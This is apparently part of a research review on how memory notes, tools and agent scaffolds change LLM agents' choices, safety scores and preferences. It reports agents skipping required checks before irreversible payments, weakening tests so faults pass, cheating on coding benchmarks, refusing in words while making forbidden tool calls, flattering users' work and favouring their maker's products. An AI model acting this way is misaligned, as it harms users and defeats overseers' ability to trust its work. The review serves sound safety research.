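Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether memories of a user's private life affect the settings an agent chooses for professional software. They measured tool arguments, the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, rather than preferences.

The 105 scenarios cover every combination of five traits, such as impatience and thrift, and seven professional fields, with three scenarios for each. In one, a manager named Marcus asks the agent to set up fraud checks for an online flash sale. The agent's choices include how deeply to analyse each order and how many separate checks to run. Its memory records that Marcus painted his living room with a single coat and cancelled his backup internet connection because it felt like a waste, neither of which is a reason to run fewer fraud checks.

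The researchers tested each model on each scenario under three conditions: with no memories beyond the user's name and background, with five or six neutral memories, and with five or six biased ones. The neutral memories were as personal as the biased ones and about as long, but irrelevant to the trait (for example, Marcus drinks his coffee black). For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that mattered and calculated the degradation rate, which is the share of those settings that were worse than with no memories. If three of five settings were worse, the rate was 0.6.

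Biased memories produced rates of 0.38 to 0.83 across the eight models. Neutral memories produced 0.05 to 0.12.

Without the neutral condition, a reader would attribute every changed setting to the trait. GPT-5.4's rate of changed settings was 0.50 with biased memories and 0.07 with neutral ones, so about a seventh of the apparent effect also occurs with memories unrelated to thrift or impatience. Some of that seventh may come from having any personal text in the input, and some may be chance, because a model can choose different settings on two runs of an identical prompt. Subtracting the neutral rate removes both and leaves an effect of 0.43.

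The biased memories often used the same words as the tool's settings, which neutral memories don't control for. For example, Marcus was happy with a "surface" sanding of his floor, and "surface" was also the name of the shallowest fraud check. To test whether the shared words mattered, Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario the memories written for another scenario with the same trait, so that the words no longer matched. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85 per cent of its drift. GPT-5.4 kept 41 per cent, so more than half of its drift depended on the match between a scenario and the memories written for it.

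The high rates also don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. A language model rewrote each scenario in up to four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective version. On their five-point scale, where 1 means no drift, the first drafts averaged 1.86 and the second drafts 3.37. Dabas and colleagues therefore call the benchmark a worst-case test.

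In the main test, the researchers put the memories straight into the prompt, which bypasses writing, summarising and retrieval. A second test used three widely used memory frameworks, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem. A language model mentioned each habit in conversation, and the framework selected what to store and retrieve. Drift remained well above the neutral level. The frameworks often dropped the personal setting, stored the habit as a general instruction, and retrieved it because its wording resembled the request. But drift also occurred when the model could read the full story about the living room, so errors in how the model acts on a memory are enough to cause it.

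The model seems to treat such memories much as it treats instructions. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity under system prompts that required a trait and prompts that required its opposite. Biased memories moved the activity in the same direction as the prompts requiring the trait. Pushing the activity the other way restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 drifted calls. This fits a model acting on its estimate of what Marcus would want better than one that has itself become thrifty, though the experiment can't exclude the latter.

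Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, where private and professional matters never mix. On harder cases, in which some personal memories were relevant, the filter kept only 61 per cent of the memories the model needed.

### Skipped checks and weakened tests

Liang and colleagues let agents form their own memories instead of giving them prewritten ones. They tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6, first in harmless sessions and then in new sessions where the lesson from the first no longer applied. The agent got either no memory, a transcript of the earlier session, or a note it had written itself. Like the tool-drift study, this one measured behaviour.

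In one experiment, the agent did a small clean-up job, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking. The later tasks had a median stakes rating of 9 out of 10, compared with 2 for the clean-up jobs, and in each one the agent could discover a reason to check with the user first. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a month-end configuration that would send about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. It raised the problem in all ten runs without memory. In all ten runs with its note in memory, it applied the configuration without comment, even though the system prompt included an instruction to be careful with irreversible actions.

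In another experiment, the agent repaired software tests that had fallen out of date. The program was correct and locked, so updating the test was the right repair. The researchers then gave the agent 50 new cases in which the test was correct and the locked program had a fault, such as giving an unknown user an administrator's rights. The right response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. The table shows how often the models acted without a required check, and how often they changed a test so that it no longer caught the fault.

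| Model | Unsafe action, no memory | Unsafe action, transcript | Unsafe action, note | Weakened test, no memory | Weakened test, transcript | Weakened test, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

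The unsafe-action figures average the everyday and coding scenarios, 100 of each. GPT-5.6 also weakened more tests with notes (96 per cent) than without memory (36 per cent). Fable 5's rate for weakened tests is low partly because 39 per cent of its sessions with notes ended in refusals, which counted as harmless.

These effects are large, but each rate for weakened tests comes from only six series of notes per model. Opus 4.8 weakened 8 per cent of tests after five repair sessions, 41 per cent after ten and 18 per cent after fifteen. More experience with repairs is unlikely to make the rate rise and then fall like this, so the contents of a few notes probably account for much of the variation.

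On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes from the repair sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent. Part of that rise came from more runs finishing, because the researchers stopped runs at 300 messages and counted those as honest. Among runs that finished, the rate rose from 60 to 95 per cent. For Opus 4.7, the overall rate rose by 19 points, but the rate among finished runs rose only from 88 to 95 per cent, so most of the increase came from finishing more often. Both measures are imperfect because an agent can finish a run by cheating.

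### Errors in writing and errors in acting

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a harmless session can lead to a harmful action. In the first, an error in writing the memory makes it cover more situations than the session's lesson applies to. For example, "No need to check with me", said about one file, is saved as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation", and the agent later skips a check on a different file. In the second, the error happens when the agent acts, because it applies the memory to a situation that even the memory as written does not cover.

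A transcript records exactly what happened, so any harm it causes must come from the acting step. By this reasoning, errors in acting account for all of Sonnet 4.6's increase with transcripts, from 0.5 to 33 per cent.

The remaining 47-point increase, from 33 to 80 per cent, is not necessarily due to errors in writing the notes. A note is also shorter and more direct than a transcript, so the model may apply it more broadly even if its wording is accurate. The researchers had a language model rate the breadth of 599 notes on a scale from 0 to 4. It rated 93 per cent of them broader than the original instruction, by two levels on average. Yet notes rated 2 or below were only slightly safer, leading to unsafe actions 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for notes rated 4.

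That comparison may understate the importance of writing, because the typical instruction was at level 1 and a note at level 2 is already too broad. Another result also suggests that writing matters. When Sonnet 4.6's memory file already held a long profile of the user, the model wrote fewer notes as standing rules, and its unsafe actions fell from 80 to 53 per cent. The notes that did state standing rules were as harmful as before. A more direct test would add the missing condition ("for this file only") to the same notes by hand and measure how much of the harm remains.

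### A choice between two poems

One experiment by Liang and colleagues uses the forced-choice format of preference research. The model reads two poems, is told that the user wrote one, and must name the better one with a single letter. It has already written notes about users who described a painful event and asked for kindness, or about users who had been harmed by uncritical feedback.

With notes about kindness, Sonnet 4.6 chose the user's poem over a better one in 55 per cent of pairs, up from 21 per cent. With notes about honest criticism, Opus 4.7 chose the user's poem in 24 per cent of pairs where that poem was better, down from 55 per cent. The two kinds of note moved choices in opposite directions, so the presence of a note alone can't explain both results.

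Memory can reverse a choice that was consistent without it. Opus 4.8 rejected one user's poem in all 40 trials without memory, but chose it in all four trials where its memory contained a note that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling "picked apart".

The notes probably didn't change the model's taste in poetry, because they concern how to treat the user's work. Showing the model the same pairs without naming an author would help to test this. If the notes then had no effect on its choices, they would have changed only how the model treats the user, not how it ranks the poems.

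### What repeated summarising does

The notes in these experiments came from at most fifteen short sessions. An agent used over a longer period also has to shorten its memory. It often does this by replacing old text with a summary, then later summarising that summary together with new material. If the first summary leaves out that the user wanted a sorted list only because of a deadline, the second can't restore that detail.

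*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) found that after three rounds, each of which added a new conversation, the summaries retained 36.8 per cent of what the test asked about from the original conversation. This is equivalent to keeping about 72 per cent each round, and at that rate about 4 per cent would remain after ten rounds. Retention was higher for general knowledge (62.0 per cent) than for corrections to how the agent should do something (36.3 per cent).

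Drift can have a direction when summaries drop conditions and keep conclusions, whereas losing details at random might only weaken the influence of memory. "Chose sorting because the list was urgent" becomes "chose sorting" and then "prefers sorting", and each version applies to more situations than the last. If the agent then sorts more often, it also produces more notes about sorting. Lam and colleagues describe such feedback loops, in which errors in memory build up instead of staying within one answer, but they present a conceptual framework and don't test how common the loops are.

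Experiments on task performance show that rewriting memories can add errors as well as lose information. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without memory, then did worse on the same puzzles when it used lessons that a model had repeatedly rewritten. The rewriting dropped useful details and added false rules, even though the correct solutions were available at every step.

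An agent's account of its own conduct can change as well. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), an agent in a simulated household ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After it found such objects in later sessions, the stored explanation for its earlier failures became that searching took too many moves. That may well be correct, but because the explanation changed later, researchers can't read such a memory as a log of what the agent thought at the time and should keep the original transcripts.

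How much damage summarising does depends on the memory system. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) ran 20 rounds of consolidation on a memory organised as a network of linked entries. About a quarter of newly written entries contained invented content from the start, but that share didn't grow (it went from 26.6 to 24.7 per cent), so errors don't always accumulate. However, the system retained 12 to 13 per cent fewer rare facts.

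*Governance Decay* (2026) found that summaries weaken mild rules specific to one deployment but leave strong general norms intact. A researcher who tested only whether an agent still avoids harmful tasks could therefore miss a shift in its choices between ordinary tasks.

### Restoring the prompt but keeping the memory

If memory changes an agent gradually, undoing what started the change may not bring back its earlier behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested this by editing an agent's description of itself, giving it memories, and then restoring the original description while leaving the memories in place.

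The first experiment used GPT-4.1 mini. The model's original description called for caution, and the edited one called for quick, decisive answers. Under the edited description, the model talked with users who repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, and it could save what they said. GPT-4.1 then scored its answers to five workplace problems for decisiveness. The average score was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the edited one, with or without memory. After the original description was restored, the average was 5.4, so 3.4 points of the 5-point increase, or 68 per cent, remained.

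Tallam interprets this as a change in the agent that persists after its visible cause is gone. A simpler explanation is that the saved notes recorded the users' wish for speed, and the agent kept acting on it. One could test between these explanations by saving the same requests under the original description and checking whether the score also reaches 5.4.

A second experiment, a pilot for a larger study, tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten security problems. The memory consisted of 50 short technical questions and answers. Tallam used edit distance and embedding distance, rather than a judge, to compare each response with the one the same model gave with the original description and no memory. Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Embedding distance compares the lists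 of numbers a language model produces to represent the meaning of each text.

| Model and measure | Edited description | Edited, with memory | Restored, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, edit distance | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4o mini, embedding distance | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, edit distance | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.717 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, embedding distance | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 |

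Memory added only 3 to 7 per cent to the effect of the edited description when measured by edit distance. When measured by embedding distance, it added 28 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 42 per cent for Haiku, which is harder to dismiss. After the description was restored, the responses were hardly any closer to the originals than they had been with the edited description alone, and Haiku's were slightly further away by embedding distance.

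The pilot can't show that the agent carried anything over from its time under the edited description. Tallam wrote the 50 questions and answers in advance and used the same ones whichever description the agent had. The restored agent was a model with its original description and 50 short answers in its input. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate the effect of memory from a general sensitivity to added text, and plans a study of 2,700 responses that includes cleared memory and irrelevant filler.

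The pilot also does not measure how much answers to the same prompt ordinarily vary. Such answers often differ in wording, but the pilot compares the original responses only with themselves, which gives a distance of zero.

### Why wording is a poor measure of preference

Edit distance depends heavily on length. GPT-4o mini's responses averaged 1,580 characters originally and 318 with the edited description and memory. Turning a 318-character text into a 1,580-character one takes at least 1,262 insertions, which alone gives a distance of 0.80. The measured distance was 0.829, so nearly all of it could come from shorter answers.

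Edit distance ignores what the model chose, even when answers are the same length. "I would rather do the sorting" and "I would rather not do the sorting" express opposite choices, but their edit distance is only 0.12. A one-word answer, "Sorting", and an 80-character explanation of the same choice are at least 0.91 apart. Embedding distance is less sensitive to length, but it also depends on topic and tone as well as the decision, so two long answers about sorting can be close together while recommending different things. A preference study should record which option the model picks and analyze the wording separately.

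### Profiles before and after memory

No published study appears to elicit an agent's full preference profile, let the agent build up memory over many sessions, and then elicit the profile again. The existing evidence on memory concerns tool settings, skipped checks, judgments of other people's work and the wording of answers, and relates only indirectly to the agent's own preferences.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. The researchers had models play people with assigned values in repeated conversations, then compared each character's values in its first two conversations with those in its complete history. By their stricter criterion, values drifted in 1.9 per cent of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent of those played by Gemma 4 E4B. The complete history includes the first two conversations, which makes the two measurements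 more alike. A model that plays an assigned character consistently may still change what it prefers when it speaks as itself.

A study of the agent's own preferences would have to separate them from the user's wishes, which fill much of an ordinary memory store. One way is to tell the agent at both tests that the user has no view on which task it picks and will not see the result. If ten sessions of notes about sorted lists still moved sorting up the agent's ranking, obedience to the user would be a less likely explanation. Neutral notes and full replay could then help narrow down the cause.

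## Tools and agent scaffolds

Saved notes affect an agent by adding text to its input. Tools also add text, and they let the model take actions besides writing a reply. The scaffold determines how much of a question reaches the model at each step. Most evidence on tools and scaffolds concerns safety scores, refusals and choices between pieces of software, and very little concerns task rankings.

### What changes when a model gets tools

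Tools give an agent more ways to respond when it is asked to choose between two tasks. Besides asking the user which one to do, an agent with file search can look for a list that somebody has already sorted. A researcher who scores only the two tasks has to decide how to treat these other responses.

Tools also change how much work each task takes, as the sorting tool did in the earlier example, and the amount of work can strongly affect a model's preferences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between single tasks, it rated many of them above doing nothing, but it rated pairs of the same tasks, done one after the other, below doing nothing. A tool that halves the work in a task could therefore make a model prefer the task to doing nothing when it otherwise wouldn't.

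Giving an agent tools also changes the form of its answer. A tool call is a structured request with a fixed name and fixed fields, so the agent may have no way to answer "it depends". The scaffold also runs the call immediately, whereas a reply of "B" has no effect until someone acts on it. In most experiments the tools are simulated and no money or data moves, but the model's input usually describes the tools as real.

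The answer format alone can change how strongly a model prefers a task. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks from a set of twelve: "Do nothing", "Do anything you like", and ten from Anthropic's lists of what Claude Opus 4 liked most and least. In one condition, the models replied in free text and a second model identified their choice. In the other, the software accepted only a structured answer naming one of the options. With "Do nothing" fixed at zero, every task's score kept the same sign in both formats, so neither model went from liking a task to disliking it, but the strength of the preferences often changed substantially.

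Refusals explain part of the difference. In free text, both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, which left few comparisons for scoring those tasks. But for some tasks the confidence intervals in the two formats did not overlap, so missing data can't explain all of it. Free text also let the models reason before answering. The study measured only stated preferences, since the models never had to do the tasks, and a structured answer is only part of what a tool call involves. Even with these limits, the result is a reason to avoid comparing a chatbot's free-text ranking with an agent's tool calls.

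### How three scaffolds pass on a question

Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* is one of the largest controlled tests of how scaffolds affect safety benchmark scores. It compares asking a question directly with using three common scaffold designs. A question might be "Ana and Ben left the office. Who forgot the keys?", with the options Ana, Ben and "can't be determined".

In ReAct (reasoning and acting), the model gets the whole question and writes a thought. It can then call a tool, read the result and write another thought, for up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, the model answers the whole question, and a second call to the same model is prompted to criticise any unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content in the answer. The first agent may then revise its answer once.

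In map-reduce, one call splits the question into smaller ones, such as "What does the passage state about the keys?" Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one of these without seeing the original question. A last call, the reducer, receives the workers' answers along with the original question and its options, and chooses one of the options.

Gringras tested six models in all four set-ups on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions for sycophancy. The fourth benchmark, which combines XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

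Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main comparisons and the two-point limits for equivalence before collecting the data. Gringras later added a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, and replaced the original sycophancy questions, which turned out to test knowledge about AI. The sycophancy results cover five models because the provider had served a different Gemini model for those questions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped build the testing software, but the map-reduce result still holds without it, with a fall of 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

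Pooled over models and benchmarks, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 per cent under ReAct, 75.0 per cent under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6 per cent under map-reduce. The rates under ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were equivalent to the rate for direct answers within the registered limits. The table gives the change in percentage points for each model.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
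|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

### Where the answer options went

The most likely cause of the map-reduce losses is that the workers almost never saw the answer options. Gringras traced the options by recording the inputs to each call for 150 questions. The call that splits the question received options in 75 cases (the other questions may have had none). Only eight of the 423 worker inputs contained anything that looked like an option. The reducer received the options in 75 cases, but it was combining answers that the workers had written without them.

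In the example about the keys, a worker that isn't given the option "can't be determined" may guess a culprit, and the reducer may then pick the matching name. DeepSeek chose a biased answer to 2.7 per cent of BBQ's ambiguous questions when asked directly and to 28.9 per cent under map-reduce.

Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and retested five models on 200 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Across all five models, direct questions produced 854 safe answers out of 1,000, ordinary map-reduce produced 681, and map-reduce with the options restored produced 784. Restoring the options recovered about 60 per cent of the loss overall, with 91 per cent for Opus, 40 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

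A small test with other software supports the same conclusion. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 under a version that also shows workers the original question. That version was built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's account of an earlier edition of the study, went too far in concluding that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". It relied partly on an experiment in which scaffolding made almost no difference once the question format was held constant. But every worker in that experiment received the whole question, so it couldn't measure the effect of a scaffold dropping part of the question. The current edition of the study acknowledges this limit.

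Lost options also don't explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions on sycophancy, because the test that restored those options did not include the sycophancy questions. A typical sycophancy question describes the user and their politics, then asks for an opinion. Gringras checked whether the smaller questions each model wrote repeated the user's leanings, values or opinions. Opus resisted agreeing with the user in 18.7 per cent of its final answers when its smaller questions repeated these details, and in 46.0 per cent when they didn't. For Llama the figures were 12.4 and 35.8 per cent. Opus repeated such details in half of its cases and Llama in a quarter.

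Splitting a question into parts may help a model that would otherwise agree with nearly everyone, provided the parts leave out the user's views. Llama had a lot of room to improve, since it resisted in only 11 per cent of direct answers. But the comparison is between different questions, and those that are hard to split without mentioning politics may also be ones on which models tend to agree with the user.

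Preference questions would have a similar problem. If map-reduce splits "Would you rather sort names or write metaphors?" into one question about the uses of sorting and another about good metaphors, no worker chooses between the two tasks. The reducer chooses after reading two short essays, and its answer may depend on which essay is more persuasive.

### Why a small average can hide large changes

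On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the pooled score by less than half a point because increases for some models nearly cancelled decreases for others. The five models' scores changed by an average of 8.9 points, regardless of direction. Pooling hid smaller changes under ReAct in the same way. ReAct's pooled result passed the equivalence test, which had limits of two points, but the scores of Llama, Mistral and Gemini each changed by more than that.

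Averaging over questions also hides changes. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the pooled score by only 0.8 points, but it cut accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent on BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer, and raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points. The wording of the critic's prompt plausibly explains the BBQ drop. In a follow-up that kept the number of calls the same, neutral prompts changed BBQ scores by less than four points, while prompts that insisted on searching for bias lowered them in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Models told to look hard for bias more often answered "can't be determined" when the passage gave the answer.

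Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5 per cent of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds can still matter, since one of the three produces an extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Their share of the variance is small mainly because each outcome is a single answer, scored 0 or 1. When about 74 per cent of answers are safe, the variance of these scores is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. The four pooled scores (75.9, 75.1, 75.0 and 68.6 per cent) have a variance of only about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.4 per cent of 0.19 and close to the published figure. An effect that averages out across models, such as the one on sycophancy, adds almost nothing to this share.

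### Whether the scaffolds had working tools

None of the scaffolds had a memory store or could look anything up outside the question. ReAct had a calculator, a text search that covered only the prompt, and a scratchpad. The model called one of these in 24 per cent of the ReAct records with the relevant data (3,517 of 14,441). The program called the model again only after a tool call, so in the other 76 per cent the model gave a single answer under a longer prompt. If the whole fall of 0.8 points came from the records with tool calls, the fall in those records would be about 3 points, which is outside the limits. The near-zero result is therefore evidence more about a style of prompting than about tools, and Gringras acknowledges that it may not hold for agents with outside tools.

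*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested scaffolds with working tools, including a web browser or search, a command line and Python. GAIA's questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, so the study measures capability. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 percentage points across three scaffolds when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those attempts counted as wrong. This model did worst with the ReAct scaffold, but that scaffold's tools were slightly different, which may explain some of the gap.

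A gap that large could look like a change of preference. A model might avoid a research task under a scaffold where it expects to fail and choose the same task under one where it expects to succeed. To check, researchers would need to record how often the agent chooses each task in each configuration and how often it completes it.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Several researchers have compared models' statements about a harmful request with their actions when they have tools. These experiments measure whether a model refuses a task, but not how it ranks a set of tasks.

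Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. One version of each request was for plain chat, and the other was for a model with five tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. The agents had no memory, scratchpad or planner. Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it left out a required approval. The table shows how often five models refused in chat, and how often they made an unsafe tool call for a request they had refused in chat.

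| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on a refused request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama appear equally cautious in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls partly reflects infrequent tool use rather than good judgment. It called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools for only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama.

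The two versions of a request also differed in wording, because the version with tools named the tools to use. A model that refuses a request once may comply when asked again, even in chat. Running each chat prompt twice would show how much of the gap comes from this inconsistency. Changing the system prompt made a large difference for some models. A reminder about safety lowered Gemma's rate from 25 to 3 per cent, but Mistral's only from 25 to 23.

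Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat, and measured its strength just before each model began to answer. The pattern was weaker with tools present in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Given one unsafe run and one safe one, choosing the run with the weaker pattern would identify the unsafe run 76 to 86 per cent of the time. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model then made no call. So tools seem to weaken part of what produces a refusal, though this does not explain the whole gap.

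In *Mind the GAP* (not to be confused with Mahajan and colleagues' *Mind the Gap*), Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for contradictions between a model's final message and its tool calls within a single run. They gave six leading models requests for protected data, many of them written to get around safety training, and checked 17,420 runs. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs but also made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79 per cent). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7 per cent.

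Some of these runs are not real contradictions. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the final message, written after all tool calls had ended, and in most of the six fields they tested, they counted any call to a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden. An agent that opened a file, saw what it contained and then declined to share it would therefore count as refusing in its text while making a forbidden call. This explanation works less well for GPT-5.2, which sometimes blanked out personal details in its message while passing the real values to a tool.

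The system prompt again had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 16 per cent of runs when the prompt encouraged tool use and 73 per cent when it stressed safety. Claude's range was narrower, from 74 to 95 per cent. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74 per cent of runs, and when Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one call, all six models were safe in 11 to 24 per cent of those runs. They attribute Claude's advantage mainly to tool avoidance. But not calling a tool is also the natural way to refuse, so excluding those runs removes many cases in which a model did the right thing.

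Claude's written reasoning suggests one way tools change a choice. In one run, it recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. A model in plain chat has no such controls to rely on. The same model could therefore be equally unwilling to leak a password in both settings, yet behave differently with tools because it expects the access controls to stop the leak.

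*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that, for choices under uncertainty, preferences inferred from models' choices describe their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do. This fits the results on refusals but is not evidence about tool calls.

### Choosing between tools that do the same job

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures bias in tool choice by offering models several tools that can do the same job equally well, so that they have little reason to favour any of them. The researchers collected ten groups of five interchangeable online services, such as weather forecasts, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models chose a service for each request five times, with the list rotated so that every service came first once.

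For each group, they compared the share of choices P that each of the K services received with an even split:

δ = ½ Σ |P(i) − 1/K|

If one of five services gets 60 per cent of the choices and the others get 10 per cent each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1), or 0.4. A second δ was calculated for positions in the list, and the two were averaged.

| Model | Bias towards a service | Bias towards a position | Average |
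|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

These averages are larger than they look. A model that always picked the same service would score 0.8 for services and zero for positions, an average of 0.4. A model that always picked the first service in the list would also average 0.4. Two of the models have averages close to 0.4.

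A close match between the request and a service's description was the strongest predictor of which service a model picked, and small changes to descriptions shifted the choices. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B used a tool more than seven times as often as an identical one when its description included one extra sentence. The sentence called the tool the most effective function for the purpose and urged its use "whenever possible".

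These biases matter for preference tests in which each task is a tool call. If the sorting job's tool has a livelier description than the metaphor job's, or always comes first in the list, the model may appear to like sorting. Researchers can rotate the list to control for order, but they would also need to write several versions of each description and swap them between trials.

### Coding agents and their makers' products

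*The Quiet Bundling*, which tests whether coding agents favour the products of the company that made them, reports the clearest case of a scaffold reversing a choice. The experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, two scaffolds that let a model write and run software from a command line.

When Claude and Codex agents graded 25 pieces of code labelled as the work of Claude, Codex or a human, neither meaningfully favoured its own maker's model. In the second experiment, each agent had to add an AI service to 25 programs. Given a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80 per cent of the time and Codex almost always used OpenAI's. The researchers then told each agent that the rival's kit was faster and better documented. Codex mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's in 88 per cent of runs.

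In the same test without a scaffold, the same Claude model chose Anthropic's kit in 22 per cent of runs, and in 16 per cent when told that OpenAI's was better. In the third experiment, the agents were asked to appoint an AI model to roles such as judging a contract dispute. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude appointed itself in 92 per cent of runs inside Claude Code and 7 per cent outside it.

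| Claude Opus 4.6, when told a rival was better | In Claude Code | Without the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Anthropic's software kit | 88% | 16% |
| Appointed itself as judge | 92% | 7% |

The researchers attribute the first difference to a list of "skills" that Claude Code supplies to the model. One skill covers building with Anthropic's kit, and in one recorded line of reasoning the model cited that skill's description as a reason to choose Anthropic. The description covers only when to use the skill and does not tell the model to prefer the company's products. The researchers have no such record for the appointments, and suggest that the scaffold reminds the model more generally that it is Claude.

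Their explanation for the software kit is plausible, but they compared the full scaffold with none at all, so the system prompt, the tools and the list of skills all changed together. The skill may also have made Anthropic's kit easier to use, in which case part of the effect would reflect convenience rather than preference. Deleting that one skill and keeping the rest of Claude Code would test the explanation directly. If the model then chose Anthropic's kit about as rarely as it does without the scaffold, a few lines of text would account for nearly all of the apparent preference. Adding a similar skill for OpenAI's kit would show whether the model follows any listed skill or only those that favour its maker.

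## How far preferences carry over to other tasks

Claude chose its maker's software kit far more often inside a coding program than outside it, but the program changed the prompt, tools and list of skills at the same time. A cleaner test changes only the task setting, meaning the job the model is doing when it chooses. For example, a model might say, when asked directly, that Brazil has better "vibes" than Switzerland. A magazine that uses the model to write travel articles would want to know whether it also favors Brazil in those articles.

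### One question in five settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models the same questions in five settings. In four settings, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog (vlog) script. The fifth, which they call neutral, contained only the question.

For each setting, the prompt opened with a line that told the model what it was writing. The question and its two options came next, followed by a line that told the model to approach the choice as part of that piece of writing. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before picking an option. It had no tools or saved notes, and the prompt didn't assign it a character.

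The first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of opinion, such as which country has cooler people, and the other two were democracy and life expectancy. The second compared 50 outcomes, most of them from the collection by Mazeika and colleagues. Together, the two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model's choices between countries differed from one setting to another. They found a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. Such differences were most frequent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (33 of 60 comparisons) and least frequent for Llama 3.1 8B (15 of 60).

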